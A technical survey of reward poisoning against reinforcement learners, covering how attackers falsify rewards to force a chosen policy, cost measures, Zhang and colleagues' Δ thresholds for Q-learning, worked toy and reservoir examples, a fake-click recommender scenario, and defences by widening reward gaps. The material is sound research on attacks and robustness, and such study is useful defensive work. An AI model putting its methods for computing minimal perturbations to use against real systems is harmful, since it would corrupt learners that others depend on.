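# Feasibility conditions and cost bounds for reward poisoning of reinforcement learners

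## The attack, the learner, and how success and cost are counted

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program takes actions, receives a number called a reward for each one, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. In reward poisoning, an attacker changes the rewards the program receives during training, but nothing else in its environment, to make it adopt a rule of behaviour the attacker chose beforehand.

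An online shop's recommender is a typical target of reward poisoning. It shows each visitor one product, and counts a click as a reward of 1 and no click as 0. A seller who wants his product shown pays people to click on it. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) lists clicks, purchases and dwell time as rewards that recommenders take from their users, and *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a seller who posts fake purchases, reviews and comments. Fake clicks can only raise a reward, but many of the attacks in this literature also need to lower rewards, which requires access to the click log or, where the reward is a rating, bad reviews. If the seller can falsify only a limited amount in total, or can shift each reward only a little, the questions are which display rules he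 can still force on the recommender and the least he must falsify to do it.

Reward poisoning differs from a test-time attack, which tampers with what a trained program perceives, such as a few pixels in a video game. A test-time attack leaves the program's rule of behaviour unchanged, and the harm ends when the tampering does. Reward poisoning also differs from reward shaping, in which a designer alters rewards to speed up learning but keeps the same best behaviour. The closest relative is *policy teaching*, which is benign. *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (2020) notes that policy teaching is another name for targeted poisoning. The mathematics is the same whether or not the person changing the rewards means well.

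### The environment and its values

Almost all the theory models the learner's environment as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of moving to each next state and depend only on the current state and action. A policy assigns an action to every state. The policy the attacker wants the learner to adopt is the target policy, and its actions are target actions.

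There are two conventions for adding up the rewards a policy earns over time. In the first, a reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. In the second, experience is divided into episodes of H steps, the environment resets after each episode, and the rewards within an episode are added without discounting. Under either convention, the Q-value of an action in a state is the expected total reward from taking that action in that state and following a stated policy afterwards.

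*Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) uses an environment small enough to work out by hand. It has two states, A and B, and two actions, *stay* and *move*. Staying gives a reward of 1, moving gives 0, and γ is 0.9. The best policy is to stay forever. If the learner follows it after the first action, the Q-value of staying is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and the Q-value of moving is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the learner instead moved forever after the first action, the Q-values would be 1 for staying and 0 for moving.

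The attacker's target policy is to move in both states. The suboptimality gap is the Q-value of the best action minus that of the target action, calculated without poisoning and assuming the best policy is followed afterwards. In each state of this environment, the gap is 10 − 9 = 1, which is the difference that false reward has to make up for.

### Two kinds of learner

Q-learning, the algorithm that Zhang and colleagues attack, keeps a table with one estimated Q-value for every pair of state and action. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, the learner revises a single entry:

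new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)]

The maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′. The bracketed term is a new estimate of the entry, equal to the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one observation moves the old estimate. The learner chooses actions by the ε-greedy rule. With probability 1 − ε it takes the action with the highest entry for its current state, and with probability ε, the exploration rate, it picks one of all the actions at random.

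Suppose the table already holds the correct values of 10 for staying and 9 for moving, and α is 0.5. The learner is in A, explores, and moves to B. The honest reward is 0, but the attacker reports 3. The entry for moving from A becomes 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × (3 + 0.9 × 10) = 10.5. This is above the 10 for staying, so the learner's greedy choice in A is now to move. The next time it moves from A, it receives the honest 0, and the entry drops to 0.5 × 10.5 + 0.5 × 9 = 9.75, which makes staying the greedy choice again. Because honest rewards undo the change, an attacker who wants a lasting effect has to keep falsifying rewards.

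Several later papers assume no particular algorithm, only that the learner is efficient. They measure efficiency by regret, the total reward a learner loses compared with always following the best policy. A no-regret learner is one whose regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes T, which is written o(T) or called "sublinear". If regret is 10√T, for instance, the loss per episode is 0.1 after 10,000 episodes and 0.01 after a million. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, work with "order-optimal" learners, whose regret grows like √T apart from logarithmic factors. Rakhsha and colleagues (2021) count T in single steps and assume that the number of steps in which the learner takes a clearly inferior action is sublinear. They add that sublinear regret guarantees this, and that well-known algorithms such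 as UCRL2 and UCBVI qualify.

An ε-greedy learner with a constant ε is not a no-regret learner. It keeps acting at random in a fixed share of its steps however long it has trained, and where the random actions are worse, its regret grows in proportion to time. Results about ε-greedy Q-learning therefore do not carry over to no-regret learners, or the reverse, without further argument.

### What the attacker does and knows

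The online attack, which happens while the learner is still learning, repeats four steps:

1. The learner, in state s, picks an action a.
2. The environment moves to a next state s′ and generates a reward r.
3. The attacker observes s, a, s′ and r, and adds a number δ to the reward. It may choose δ = 0.
4. The learner receives s′ and r + δ, updates itself as if r + δ were genuine, and goes on from s′.

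The attacker does not alter the next state that the learner observes. Reward poisoning also excludes swapping the learner's action for another before it takes effect, which Rangi and colleagues also study, and altering the transition probabilities, which Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) study in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*.

Reward poisoning can also be offline, with no repeated interaction between attacker and learner. Ma and colleagues consider a batch learner, which estimates an environment from a stored data set of states, actions, rewards and next states, then computes the best policy for that estimate. The attacker edits the stored rewards once, before the learner starts. In the offline setting of the 2020 paper by Rakhsha and colleagues, the attacker changes the reward function itself, and a planner then computes the best policy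 for the altered function.

Three restrictions on δ recur. A per-step bound Δ limits the size of each change. A range restriction keeps the reported reward within the range of genuine rewards; for example, a recommender that accepts only rewards of 0 or 1 would reject a click worth −4. The restriction to protected target actions prevents the attacker from changing the reward of any action that the target policy prescribes, because the cost of doing so would keep growing after the learner had adopted that policy.

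Attackers in these papers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the environment, including its rewards and transition probabilities. The attacker in Zhang and colleagues also knows the learner's algorithm and reads its Q-table at every step, so only future random draws remain hidden. The attacker in Rakhsha and colleagues (2020) knows the environment but not the algorithm. A black-box attacker must estimate what it needs. The one in Rakhsha and colleagues (2021) starts with no knowledge of the environment or learner and sees only states, actions and rewards. It faces a sequence of learners, so it can study the environment through the early ones and attack the later ones. *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Singh, 2023) studies attacks on deep reinforcement learners, which replace the table of Q-values with a neural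 network. Its attacker has too little memory and computing power to learn from past observations at all.

The white-box assumption weakens proofs that an attack works but strengthens proofs that an attack must fail. Rakhsha and colleagues argue that warnings based on all-knowing attackers may be too pessimistic, since a real seller seldom knows the market's dynamics or the platform's ranking algorithm. But if an attacker with full knowledge must fail, so must one with less knowledge and the same powers over rewards.

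A non-adaptive attack sets δ using only the state, the action and the next state. In effect, it trains the learner on a different but unchanging reward function, so standard guarantees about learning in a fixed environment still hold, with the poisoned rewards in place of the true ones. An attacker who knows the learner's current internal state, such as its Q-table, can use that as well. Such an attack is adaptive, and it can change the reward most when the learner's preferred action is about to change. Xu and Singh call their method the "adaptive target attack", but it is non-adaptive in the sense used here because its penalty depends only on the state and on how far the chosen action is from the target action. The black-box attack of Rangi and colleagues falls between the two types, because its δ changes as its estimates of the environment improve but it never uses the learner's internal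 state.

### Quantities that go by the name of cost

Authors use the word "cost" for at least five different quantities, and an attack can be low on one and very high on another. In the two-state environment, the single false reward of 3 needed a per-step bound Δ of at least 3. Its total contamination, the sum of the absolute changes over all steps, was 3, and the number of altered steps was 1. Thirty changes of 0.1 would have the same total contamination, with a per-step bound of 0.1 and thirty altered steps. A filter that looks for outlying rewards would be more likely to catch the single large change, while an auditor who checks a random sample of records would be more likely to find one of the thirty small ones. For a recommender whose rewards are clicks, faking or deleting a click changes a reward by exactly 1, so total contamination equals the number of altered steps.

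Off-target time measures how long the attacker has to wait. It is the number of steps at which the learner's current policy differs from the target policy. After the false reward, the learner preferred to move in A but still preferred to stay in B, so every step it spent with those preferences counts as off target. Zhang and colleagues minimise only this quantity, so their attacker may change every reward forever without penalty, provided each change stays within the per-step bound. They also judge the learner by its table rather than its actions. An ε-greedy learner will sometimes stay at random even after its table favours moving in every state, so a count of its wrong actions would never stop rising. Rakhsha and colleagues do count actions, and average the mismatches over the run.

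The fifth quantity is the cost of an offline attack, in which the attacker changes a reward function or a data set once. This cost is the size of the change. Suppose the attacker lowers the reward for staying from 1 to −0.5 in both states. Moving forever is now worth 0, and staying once before moving forever is worth −0.5, so the target action leads by a margin m of 0.5. The size of the change is 1.5 if measured by the largest single alteration, 3 by the sum of the alterations, and about 2.1 by the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of squares. None of these figures gives the cost of the same change against an online learner. In that setting, the attacker alters the reward by 1.5 each time the learner stays, so 1,000 such steps make a total contamination of 1,500. Rakhsha and colleagues (2020) make this distinction explicitly, treating the largest alteration as the natural measure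 offline and the accumulated sum as the relevant one online.

Some authors combine these quantities. Rakhsha and colleagues define the 2021 attacker's cost at each step as the absolute change in reward, plus a penalty λ whenever the learner's action is not the target action, and average the sum over all steps and all learners. λ is a free choice, and the combined cost does not show how much comes from each term. Xu and Singh report the total change C, the largest single change B, and the average distance between the actions taken and the target actions separately, because larger values of B and C may allow a smaller distance, and a single attack need not be best on all three. Totals and averages must be converted to the same form before they are compared. For example, a total that grows like √T, divided by T, is an average that shrinks like 1/√T.

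### What "feasible" means

Ma and colleagues use the weakest definition of feasibility. They call an attack feasible if some change to the stored rewards, however large, gives the target action a higher value than every other action, by a chosen margin, in every state.

Zhang and colleagues call an attack feasible if the expected total off-target time over an endless run is finite. The learner may deviate from the target policy at first, but with certainty it eventually settles on that policy for good. The attacker works under the per-step bound Δ. Their central question is how large Δ must be, and they prove numerical thresholds for it. Their target policy can be partial, meaning that in some states the attacker may accept several actions, or any action.

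Rangi and colleagues define success by the poisoned rewards. In every state and at every step of the episode, any policy that departs from the target action there must have a strictly lower expected reward, as computed from the rewards the learner observes. This includes states that the target policy would never visit. An efficient learner then executes the target policy in a number of episodes proportional to T.

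*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) includes the attacker's budget in its definition of an attackable environment. It studies linear environments, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of numerical features of each state and action. Such an environment is "attackable" for a given target policy if, for any no-regret learner, there is an attack with total contamination o(T) that makes the learner follow the target policy in at least T − o(T) of T episodes. This must hold with high probability once T is large enough. The average contamination per episode and the share of episodes in which the learner deviates from the target policy therefore both tend to zero as T grows. The learner has to follow the target policy only in states that the policy reaches with positive probability, which is a weaker requirement than that of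 Rangi and colleagues.

The same attack can pass one of these tests and fail another. In the two-state environment, suppose the attacker swaps the rewards, so that moving appears to give 1 and staying 0. Q-learning with suitable learning rates settles on moving, so the attack is feasible with Δ = 1 by the standard of Zhang and colleagues. But the attacker alters every reward by 1 for as long as the learner runs, so total contamination equals the number of steps and the attack fails the sublinear standard. A different attack on the same environment could still meet that standard, because lowering only the reward for staying requires no change on steps where the learner moves. Against a learner with a constant ε, however, the contamination from this second attack also grows in proportion to time, because the learner keeps choosing to stay at random. The sublinear standard only makes sense for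 learners that eventually stop exploring bad actions, which is why it is stated for no-regret learners.

The required margin also differs between papers. Ma and colleagues require the target action's Q-value to exceed every other action's by m in each state, while both papers by Rakhsha and colleagues require the target policy as a whole to outscore every other policy by a fixed amount. The same value of m is therefore a different requirement in the two cases.

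| Paper | Learner | Restriction on the attacker | Success | Cost measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Batch learner that estimates an environment, then plans | Edits stored rewards once, before learning | Target action leads by m in every state | Size of the one-off change |
| Zhang and colleagues | ε-greedy Q-learning | Per-step bound Δ | Finite expected off-target time | Off-target time |
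| Rakhsha and colleagues, 2020 | Offline planner; online learner with few inferior steps | Online: protected target actions | Offline: target policy best by a margin; online: few off-target actions | Offline: size of the one-off change; online: average change per step |
| Rakhsha and colleagues, 2021 | Sequence of unknown no-regret learners | Black-box; protected target actions after an exploration phase | Few off-target actions | Average reward change plus λ per off-target action |
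| Rangi and colleagues | Order-optimal episodic learner | Protected target actions; in one setting, rewards must stay between 0 and 1 | Target policy strictly best in every state and step | Total contamination; number of altered steps |
| Xu and Singh | Deep learner with unknown algorithm | Black-box; little memory or computing power | Small average distance from target actions | Total change C; largest single change B |
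| Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues | No-regret learner in a linear environment | Sublinear total budget; white-box attack protects target actions | Target policy followed in all but a vanishing share of episodes | Total contamination |

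## Proofs for Q-learning on how large each perturbation must be

For ε-greedy Q-learning, Zhang and colleagues prove two thresholds for Δ, the per-step limit on the perturbation. If Δ is below the lower threshold, no attack can keep the learner on the target policy, however long it runs. If Δ is above the upper threshold, an attack can always succeed without using the learner's Q-table. Both thresholds are multiples of the suboptimality gap, but at γ = 0.9 the upper one is 19 times the lower, and the proofs don't establish whether an attack can succeed for Δ in between.

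An environment with one state and two actions is enough to follow the proofs. The actions, *good* and *bad*, give rewards of 1 and 0.5 and always lead back to the same state. With γ = 0.9, the true Q-values are 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 for *good* and 0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.5 for *bad*. The attacker's target is *bad*, and the gap between the two Q-values is 0.5.

### How far false rewards can move the table

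Write Q(s, a) for the true Q-value, computed from honest rewards with the best policy followed afterwards. Theorem 1 of Zhang and colleagues covers any attack that changes each reward by at most Δ. With probability 1, there is a time after which every entry of the learner's table satisfies

Q(s, a) − Δ/(1 − γ) ≤ table entry for (s, a) ≤ Q(s, a) + Δ/(1 − γ)

At γ = 0.9, an attacker who can change each reward by at most 0.1 can therefore shift no entry of the Q-table by more than 1 in the long run. This bound also holds for adaptive attackers, who may never settle into a pattern. The table need not converge under such attacks, so the proof cannot rely directly on the usual convergence theorem for Q-learning.

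The proof instead bounds the learner's Q-values between those of two imaginary copies. Both copies start from the learner's table. They choose no actions, and update on the real learner's states and actions with the same learning rates. At every step, the upper copy receives the honest reward plus Δ, and the lower copy receives the honest reward minus Δ.

The real table can never rise above the upper copy. A Q-learning update gives a larger result if the old entry, the reward or the value of the next state is larger. The upper copy's reward is always at least as large as the real one, so if the upper copy is at least as high as the real table everywhere before an update, it still is afterwards. The same argument in reverse shows that the lower copy never rises above the real table. For example, suppose all three tables hold the true values in the one-state environment, with Δ = 0.1 and a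 learning rate α of 0.5. If the learner takes *bad* and the attacker adds 0.06 to the reward, the real entry becomes 0.5 × 9.5 + 0.5 × (0.56 + 9) = 9.53, which lies between the lower copy's 9.45 and the upper copy's 9.55.

Unlike the real learner, the copies converge, because adding a constant to every reward gives them another ordinary environment. An extra Δ at every step adds Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + … = Δ/(1 − γ) to the value of every action in every state. The upper copy approaches the true values plus Δ/(1 − γ), the lower copy approaches the true values minus the same amount, and the real table stays between the two copies. Because the copies only approach these limits, the real table may overshoot the bound by an arbitrarily small amount, but this doesn't affect the thresholds below, which all rest on strict inequalities.

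Zhang and colleagues' proof requires learning rates that are at most 1 and add up to infinity, while their squares add up to a finite number, as with 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The infinite sum lets the learner move any distance from its starting table, and the finite sum of squares makes the effect of chance fade. A constant rate, such as the 0.9 in their experiments, violates the condition on squares. In an environment without randomness, the copies converge anyway because each update shrinks their error.

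The learner must also try every action in every state infinitely often. An ε-greedy learner with a constant ε above zero does so in any environment where purely random behaviour would. Without exploration, the theorem fails even when nobody attacks. Suppose a learner that never explores starts with every entry at 0 in the one-state environment and tries *bad* first. The entry for *bad* rises above 0, so the learner never tries *good*, whose entry stays at 0 although its true value is 10.

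The theorem gives no time by which the bound starts to hold. An attacker too weak to change the final policy may still mislead the learner for a long time early in training. How long depends on the learner's exploration and learning rates.

### Two thresholds below which attacks fail

If no entry can move by more than Δ/(1 − γ), a large enough lead cannot be overturned. With Δ = 0.02 in the one-state environment, the entry for *good* ends no lower than 10 − 0.2 = 9.8, and the entry for *bad* ends no higher than 9.5 + 0.2 = 9.7. In general, the attacker can close at most 2Δ/(1 − γ) of the distance between two actions, so the better one keeps its lead whenever

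Δ < (1 − γ)/2 × the distance between their true Q-values.

Zhang and colleagues draw two conclusions from this:

- Δ1 is (1 − γ)/2 times the smallest distance, over all states, between the best and the second-best action. If Δ is below Δ1, the best action keeps its lead in every state, and the learner ends at its original optimal policy.
- Δ2 is (1 − γ)/2 times the target policy's largest suboptimality gap in any state. If Δ is below Δ2, then in the state with that gap the learner eventually prefers a non-target action for good. Off-target time is infinite, and the attack is infeasible. Where the attacker would accept several actions in a state, the best of them determines the gap.

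For any target policy other than the optimal one, Δ1 is at most Δ2. In the one-state environment, both equal 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. Adding a third action with reward 0.9 and true value 9.9 lowers Δ1 to 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, while Δ2 for the target *bad* stays at 0.025. An attacker with Δ = 0.01 then cannot make the learner settle on *bad*, but Theorem 1 no longer guarantees that the learner settles on *good*.

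A designer who knows the true Q-values can calculate Δ1 without guessing the attacker's target policy. Δ2 requires that guess, but it often certifies robustness to much larger perturbations.

### A threshold above which an attack works

Zhang and colleagues prove that a large enough Δ suffices by starting from the table Q′ they want the learner to end with and working backwards to the rewards that produce it. In every state where the attacker has a preference, Q′ raises the true value of the target action by Δ/(1 + γ) and lowers the value of every other action by the same amount. In the other states, Q′ keeps the true values.

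In this table the target action gains 2Δ/(1 + γ) on its rivals. It leads in every state if that is more than the largest gap, which gives the threshold

Δ3 = (1 + γ)/2 × the target policy's largest suboptimality gap.

The attacker then needs rewards from which the learner would arrive at Q′. Ma and colleagues had proved that, for given transition probabilities, every table of Q-values belongs to exactly one reward function. To find it, subtract the discounted value of the next state from each entry:

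R′(s, a) = Q′(s, a) − γ × the expected value of the best action in the next state, according to Q′

The attack adds R′(s, a) minus the unpoisoned expected reward each time the learner takes action a in state s. This attack is non-adaptive, so Q-learning converges to Q′.

The changes must also stay within the per-step bound. Q′ differs from the true table by at most Δ/(1 + γ) in any entry, so the first term in the formula for R′ changes by at most Δ/(1 + γ) and the second by at most γΔ/(1 + γ). The reward therefore changes by at most their sum, (1 + γ) × Δ/(1 + γ) = Δ. The factor 1 + γ in Δ3 comes from this inequality, which is also from Ma and colleagues. The second half of their lemma shows that a reward change of at most x changes no Q-value by more than x/(1 − γ). Theorem 1 has the same factor, although Ma and colleagues prove this bound only for a fixed change to the reward function.

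Zhang and colleagues' definition of feasibility also requires the expected off-target time to be finite, which they show using a known convergence rate for Q-learning. They define a further threshold, Δ4, for a much faster adaptive attack.

When Δ2 and Δ3 use the same gap, their ratio is (1 + γ)/(1 − γ). If γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts, and both thresholds equal half the gap. The ratio is 3 at γ = 0.5, 19 at γ = 0.9 and 199 at γ = 0.99. When γ is close to 1, the range in which the learner is guaranteed to be safe is therefore only a tiny part of the range below the threshold at which the attack is guaranteed to succeed.

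### Where the two proofs lose precision

In the one-state environment, Δ2 is 0.025 and Δ3 is 0.475, but direct calculation gives a single threshold of 0.25 for the per-step bound. Both actions lead back to the same state, so they have the same future value and only their immediate rewards determine which one the learner prefers. An attacker with a per-step bound just over 0.25 can make the learner prefer *bad* by lowering the reward for *good* from 1 to just under 0.75 and raising the reward for *bad* from 0.5 to just over 0.75.

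Even an adaptive attack needs Δ to be at least 0.25 in this environment. Suppose the entry for *bad* stays above the entry for *good* from some time on. Every update then uses the entry for *bad* as the value of the future. In the long run that entry can be at most (0.5 + Δ)/(1 − γ), the value of choosing *bad* forever with the largest permitted bonus. The entry for *good* is pulled towards at least 1 − Δ plus γ = 0.9 times the entry for *bad*. For *bad* to stay ahead, its entry must therefore be at least (1 − Δ)/(1 − γ). Both conditions can hold only if 0.5 + Δ ≥ 1 − Δ, which gives Δ ≥ 0.25.

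The impossibility proof overstates the attacker's effect on the difference between two actions by a factor of ten. Theorem 1 is tight for each single entry, since an attacker who always subtracts Δ lowers it by Δ/(1 − γ). But Δ2 covers the case where the entry for *good* is at the bottom of its range while the entry for *bad* is at the top. To push *good* down that far, the attacker must lower the value of everything that follows it. The same future follows *bad*, so *bad* falls too. The attacker can therefore shift the difference by only 2Δ, whereas the proof allows for 2Δ/(1 − γ), or 20Δ.

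The proof of Δ3 is imprecise because of its choice of the table Q′. At the threshold, Q′ gives both actions a value of 9.75, close to the true 10 and 9.5. For the learner to value *bad* at 9.75, each use of it must appear to yield a reward of 0.975, so the attacker must add 0.475 each time, while the reward for *good* falls by only 0.025. The attack with the smaller per-step bound spreads the change evenly over both rewards and lets both values fall to about 7.5. This moves the table ten times as far from the true one as Q′ does, with about half the per-step bound. Zhang and colleagues consider only tables near the true one because this gives a formula that works in every environment, but an attacker has no reason to keep the values close to the true ones.

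The same happens in Ma and colleagues' two-state environment, where the target policy is to move and the gap is 1, so Δ2 is 0.05 and Δ3 is 0.95. Raising the reward for moving and lowering the reward for staying, each by just over 0.5, is already enough.

### The exact threshold for a fixed change

Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, had already described how to calculate the smallest workable change for a given environment. Their learner minimises costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. They consider non-adaptive attacks that report the same false cost whenever the learner takes the same action in the same state, and call them "stealthy" on the grounds that consistent falsification is hard to detect.

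Under such an attack Q-learning converges, so it is enough to ask which false rewards make the target policy optimal. Let V′(s) be the value, under the false rewards R′, of following the target policy forever from state s. Huang and Zhu show that the learner ends with the target policy if and only if, for every state s and every non-target action a,

R′(s, a) + γ × the expected V′ of the next state < V′(s)

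The conditions require that a learner following the target policy does worse if it departs from it for a single step in any state. They are linear inequalities, one for each pair of a state and a non-target action, because V′ depends linearly on the false rewards. Among the false rewards that satisfy all of them, the attacker looks for those closest to the honest ones.

Huang and Zhu leave the measure of closeness open. With the Euclidean norm, the search is a convex problem that standard software can solve. Minimising the number of altered state-action pairs instead makes it a much harder combinatorial problem. Zhang and colleagues minimise the largest single change. They conclude that this minimum is necessary and sufficient for any non-adaptive attack, and that it is below Δ3. Because the inequalities are strict, an attacker needs slightly more than the minimum. Letting δ also depend on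 the next state does not help a non-adaptive attacker, because Q-learning averages over next states. In the one-state environment, the conditions require only that *bad* have a higher reward than *good*, and the minimum is 0.25.

Huang and Zhu's example is a hydroelectric reservoir with three water levels and a valve that drives a turbine when open. Shutting the valve at the highest level risks an overflow and costs 30. Opening it earns 5 at the highest level and 10 at the middle one. The best policy is to open the valve at the upper two levels and shut it at the lowest, where water has to build up again. The attacker wants the valve shut at the highest level too. With γ = 0.8, the long-run cost at that level is 8.71 for shutting the valve and −26.61 for opening it, a gap of 35.32.

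Huang and Zhu calculate a "robust region" with a radius of 3.532, which means that no consistent falsification smaller than that can produce the attacker's policy. The radius is 1 − γ times the distance from the true Q-table to the nearest table with the target ordering. If distance is measured as the largest change to any entry, the distance is half the gap and the radius is exactly Δ2. Theorem 1 of Zhang and colleagues thus extends Huang and Zhu's limit on consistent falsification to attackers who change their behaviour at will.

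For this reservoir, Δ3 is 0.9 × 35.32 = 31.8, and the minimisation gives 17.66. The attacker lowers the cost of shutting the valve at the highest level by slightly more than 17.66 and raises every other cost by the same amount. Raising all costs equally would not change the ranking of policies, so the net effect is to lower that one action's cost by the whole gap. The same method works in any environment that never ends, as long as the target policy differs from the best policy in only one state. Half the gap is then always enough, although less may be sufficient.

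The minimisation can also include constraints on which rewards the attacker may change. If the attacker in the one-state environment cannot change the reward for *bad*, it has to lower the reward for *good* by more than 0.5, twice the unrestricted minimum. This is also more than Δ3, which is 0.475, because the attack behind Δ3 relies on raising the reward for the target action. Δ3 therefore does not guarantee success when the attacker cannot change the rewards for target actions.

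An attacker who can falsify costs only in certain states can sometimes control the learner's actions in the others. Huang and Zhu consider a second target policy for the reservoir, which keeps the valve shut at the highest level and open at the other two. They show that false costs at the highest level alone can make the learner adopt this policy, whatever the true costs at the other levels. If those false costs are high enough, the learner opens the valve at the lower levels to avoid reaching the highest. But if two actions in a state where the attacker cannot falsify costs lead to the same next states with the same probabilities, false costs elsewhere cannot change how the learner ranks them. The result also does not bound the size of the false costs.

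### Whether the interval can be narrower

Two more environments with the same γ of 0.9 and the same gap of 0.5 show how far apart Δ2 and Δ3 are.

The first is a fork where the learner goes left or right once and then stays on that branch. The reward at every step is 1 on the left and 0.95 on the right. The environment occasionally returns the learner to the fork, but the learner's updates ignore these resets. Going left has a value of 10 and going right has a value of 9.5, and the attacker wants the learner to go right. The branches share no later states, so the attacker can lower every reward on the left and raise every reward on the right. Changing each reward by just over 0.025 makes the right branch better, so Δ2 is exact.

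In the second environment the learner can stay, for a reward of 0.5 a step, or exit, for a reward of 10 that ends the episode. Exiting is worth 10, and staying once before exiting is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.5. The attacker wants the learner to stay, but can lower the value of exiting only by Δ, because no rewards follow it. Staying forever must therefore appear to be worth more than 10 − Δ. This requires (0.5 + Δ)/0.1 > 10 − Δ, which gives a threshold of about 0.455 for Δ.

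| Environment (γ = 0.9, gap 0.5) | Δ2 | Smallest workable Δ | Δ3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork with separate futures | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.475 |
| One state, shared future | 0.025 | 0.25 | 0.475 |
| Stay or exit | 0.025 | 0.455 | 0.475 |

A formula based only on γ and the gap therefore cannot improve on Δ2, and at γ = 0.9 it can lower Δ3 by no more than about 4%. Such a formula leaves out how much of the future the competing actions share and how often the attacker can change the rewards that follow each of them. Someone who knows the environment can solve Huang and Zhu's minimisation, which accounts for both, instead of using the interval. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues claim to recover Δ3 from their test for linear environments, which would confirm the upper end of the interval but not lower it.

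Δ2 also limits adaptive attacks, but the minimisation covers only fixed changes, and Zhang and colleagues do not prove that an adaptive attacker needs perturbations as large as a fixed attack does. An adaptive attacker does need perturbations that large in the one-state environment, and the same reasoning applies to the choice between staying and exiting. At the fork, Δ2 alone is enough to show this.

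### Wider gaps as a defence

Since all the thresholds grow with the gaps, Zhang and colleagues suggest defending the learner by designing rewards that make good actions far better than bad ones. The easiest way to widen a gap is to multiply every reward by the same number, which leaves the learner's best policy unchanged. Multiplying the rewards in the one-state environment by 10, to 10 and 5, raises the gap from 0.5 to 5 and the smallest workable Δ from 0.25 to 2.5.

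Multiplying the rewards protects the learner only if the attacker's Δ stays the same. Suppose a shop's recommender counts each click as 10 instead of 1. A faked click now also counts as 10, so a seller who pays for clicks is as powerful as before. The same is true of anyone who tampers with a measurement before the designer multiplies it. Scaling helps against an attacker who changes the reward after the multiplication and has to stay below some fixed limit, such as an alarm that goes off at any deviation above 0.3. But genuine rewards usually vary by chance, and scaling makes them vary more. If the designer has to raise the alarm's threshold in proportion to avoid false alerts, scaling no longer helps.

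The gap matters relative to the changes an attacker can make, so the designer has to alter the proportions between rewards. Ordinary reward shaping does not do this. Ma and colleagues apply it to their two-state environment, lowering the reward for staying from 1 to 0 and the reward for moving from 0 to −1. The learner's calculation then converges after one round, but the gap is still 1. Such shaping shifts the Q-values of all actions in a state by the same amount, so every threshold in this section stays the same.

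Lowering only the rewards of inferior actions widens the gaps. If rewards must stay between 0 and 1, a designer could cut the reward for *bad* to 0 and double the smallest workable Δ, from 0.25 to 0.5. In the one-state environment, 0.5 is the most that any rewards in that range can achieve, and it is still less than the change of 1 that a faked or deleted click makes to a reward. The designer must also know in advance which actions are inferior, which is usually what the learner is meant to find out.

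The defence also depends on which threshold the designer relies on. Δ1 is determined by the smallest gap between the top two actions in any state, so it is near zero if those actions are almost equally good in even one state. That may be harmless, since an attacker who swaps two equally popular products costs the shop very little. One large gap is enough to raise Δ2 against a particular target policy, because the attacker has to make the learner follow the target in every state the policy covers. But the target policy can be partial, so a seller who finds that one group of visitors prefers a rival product too strongly can drop that group from the target. Δ2 then depends only on the gaps in the remaining states.

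## Proofs on how the learner's exploration sets the length of an attack

If Δ is above Δ3, the non-adaptive attack of Zhang and colleagues has a finite expected off-target time, but that time can be too long for the attack to be useful. Q-learning updates its value for an action in a state only when the learner takes that action in that state, so the attacker can't change the learner's behaviour in a state before the learner visits it. If the learner reaches the state only by chance, the wait can grow exponentially with the number of states. An adaptive attacker can shorten the wait by using rewards to lead the learner to the right states, but this takes larger perturbations.

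### A bound on the wait under a fixed attack

The covering time L is the number of steps a learner needs to try every action in every state at least once. Zhang and colleagues prove that the off-target time of their non-adaptive attack is at most a constant times L^5. An environment that takes ten times as long to cover as another therefore has a bound 100,000 times as large.

The proof starts from a convergence rate that Even-Dar and Mansour (2003), in *Learning Rates for Q-learning*, derived for ordinary Q-learning. It carries over to the non-adaptive attack, under which the learner's table converges to Q′, the attacker's chosen table. Suppose the learning rate at step t is 1/(1 + t)^ω, with ω between 1/2 and 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − x, every entry is within a distance τ of its limit after a number of steps of order

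L^(3 + 1/ω) × (1/τ²) × (ln(1/(xτ)))^(1/ω) + L^(1/(1 − ω)) × ln(1/τ)

Zhang and colleagues get from this to L^5 in three steps:

1. In Q′ the target actions lead by a positive amount, so any table close enough to Q′ ranks them first too. Fix τ at such a distance, and it becomes part of the constant.
2. Take ω close to 1/2. The first term is then of order L^5 × (ln(1/x))², and the second, of order L², no longer matters. Solving for x shows that the probability of the learner still being off target at step t is at most C × exp(−√t / L^(5/2)), where C is a constant.
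3. The expected off-target time is the sum of these probabilities over all steps, which is at most 2C × L^5.

The exponent 5 comes from choosing ω to simplify the algebra. With the best ω, about 0.77, the exponent would be roughly 4.3. The constant is a bigger problem for the attacker. When Δ is only just above Δ3, the target actions have only slightly higher values in Q′ than the other actions, so τ must be very small. Because the bound contains 1/τ², the guaranteed time goes to infinity as Δ approaches Δ3 from above.

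The bound also does not cover the learning rates 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, although they satisfy the conditions of Theorem 1, because they correspond to ω = 1, where the exponent in the second term is infinite. Even-Dar and Mansour show that the convergence time can grow exponentially in 1/(1 − γ) with these rates, whereas it grows only polynomially when ω is below 1.

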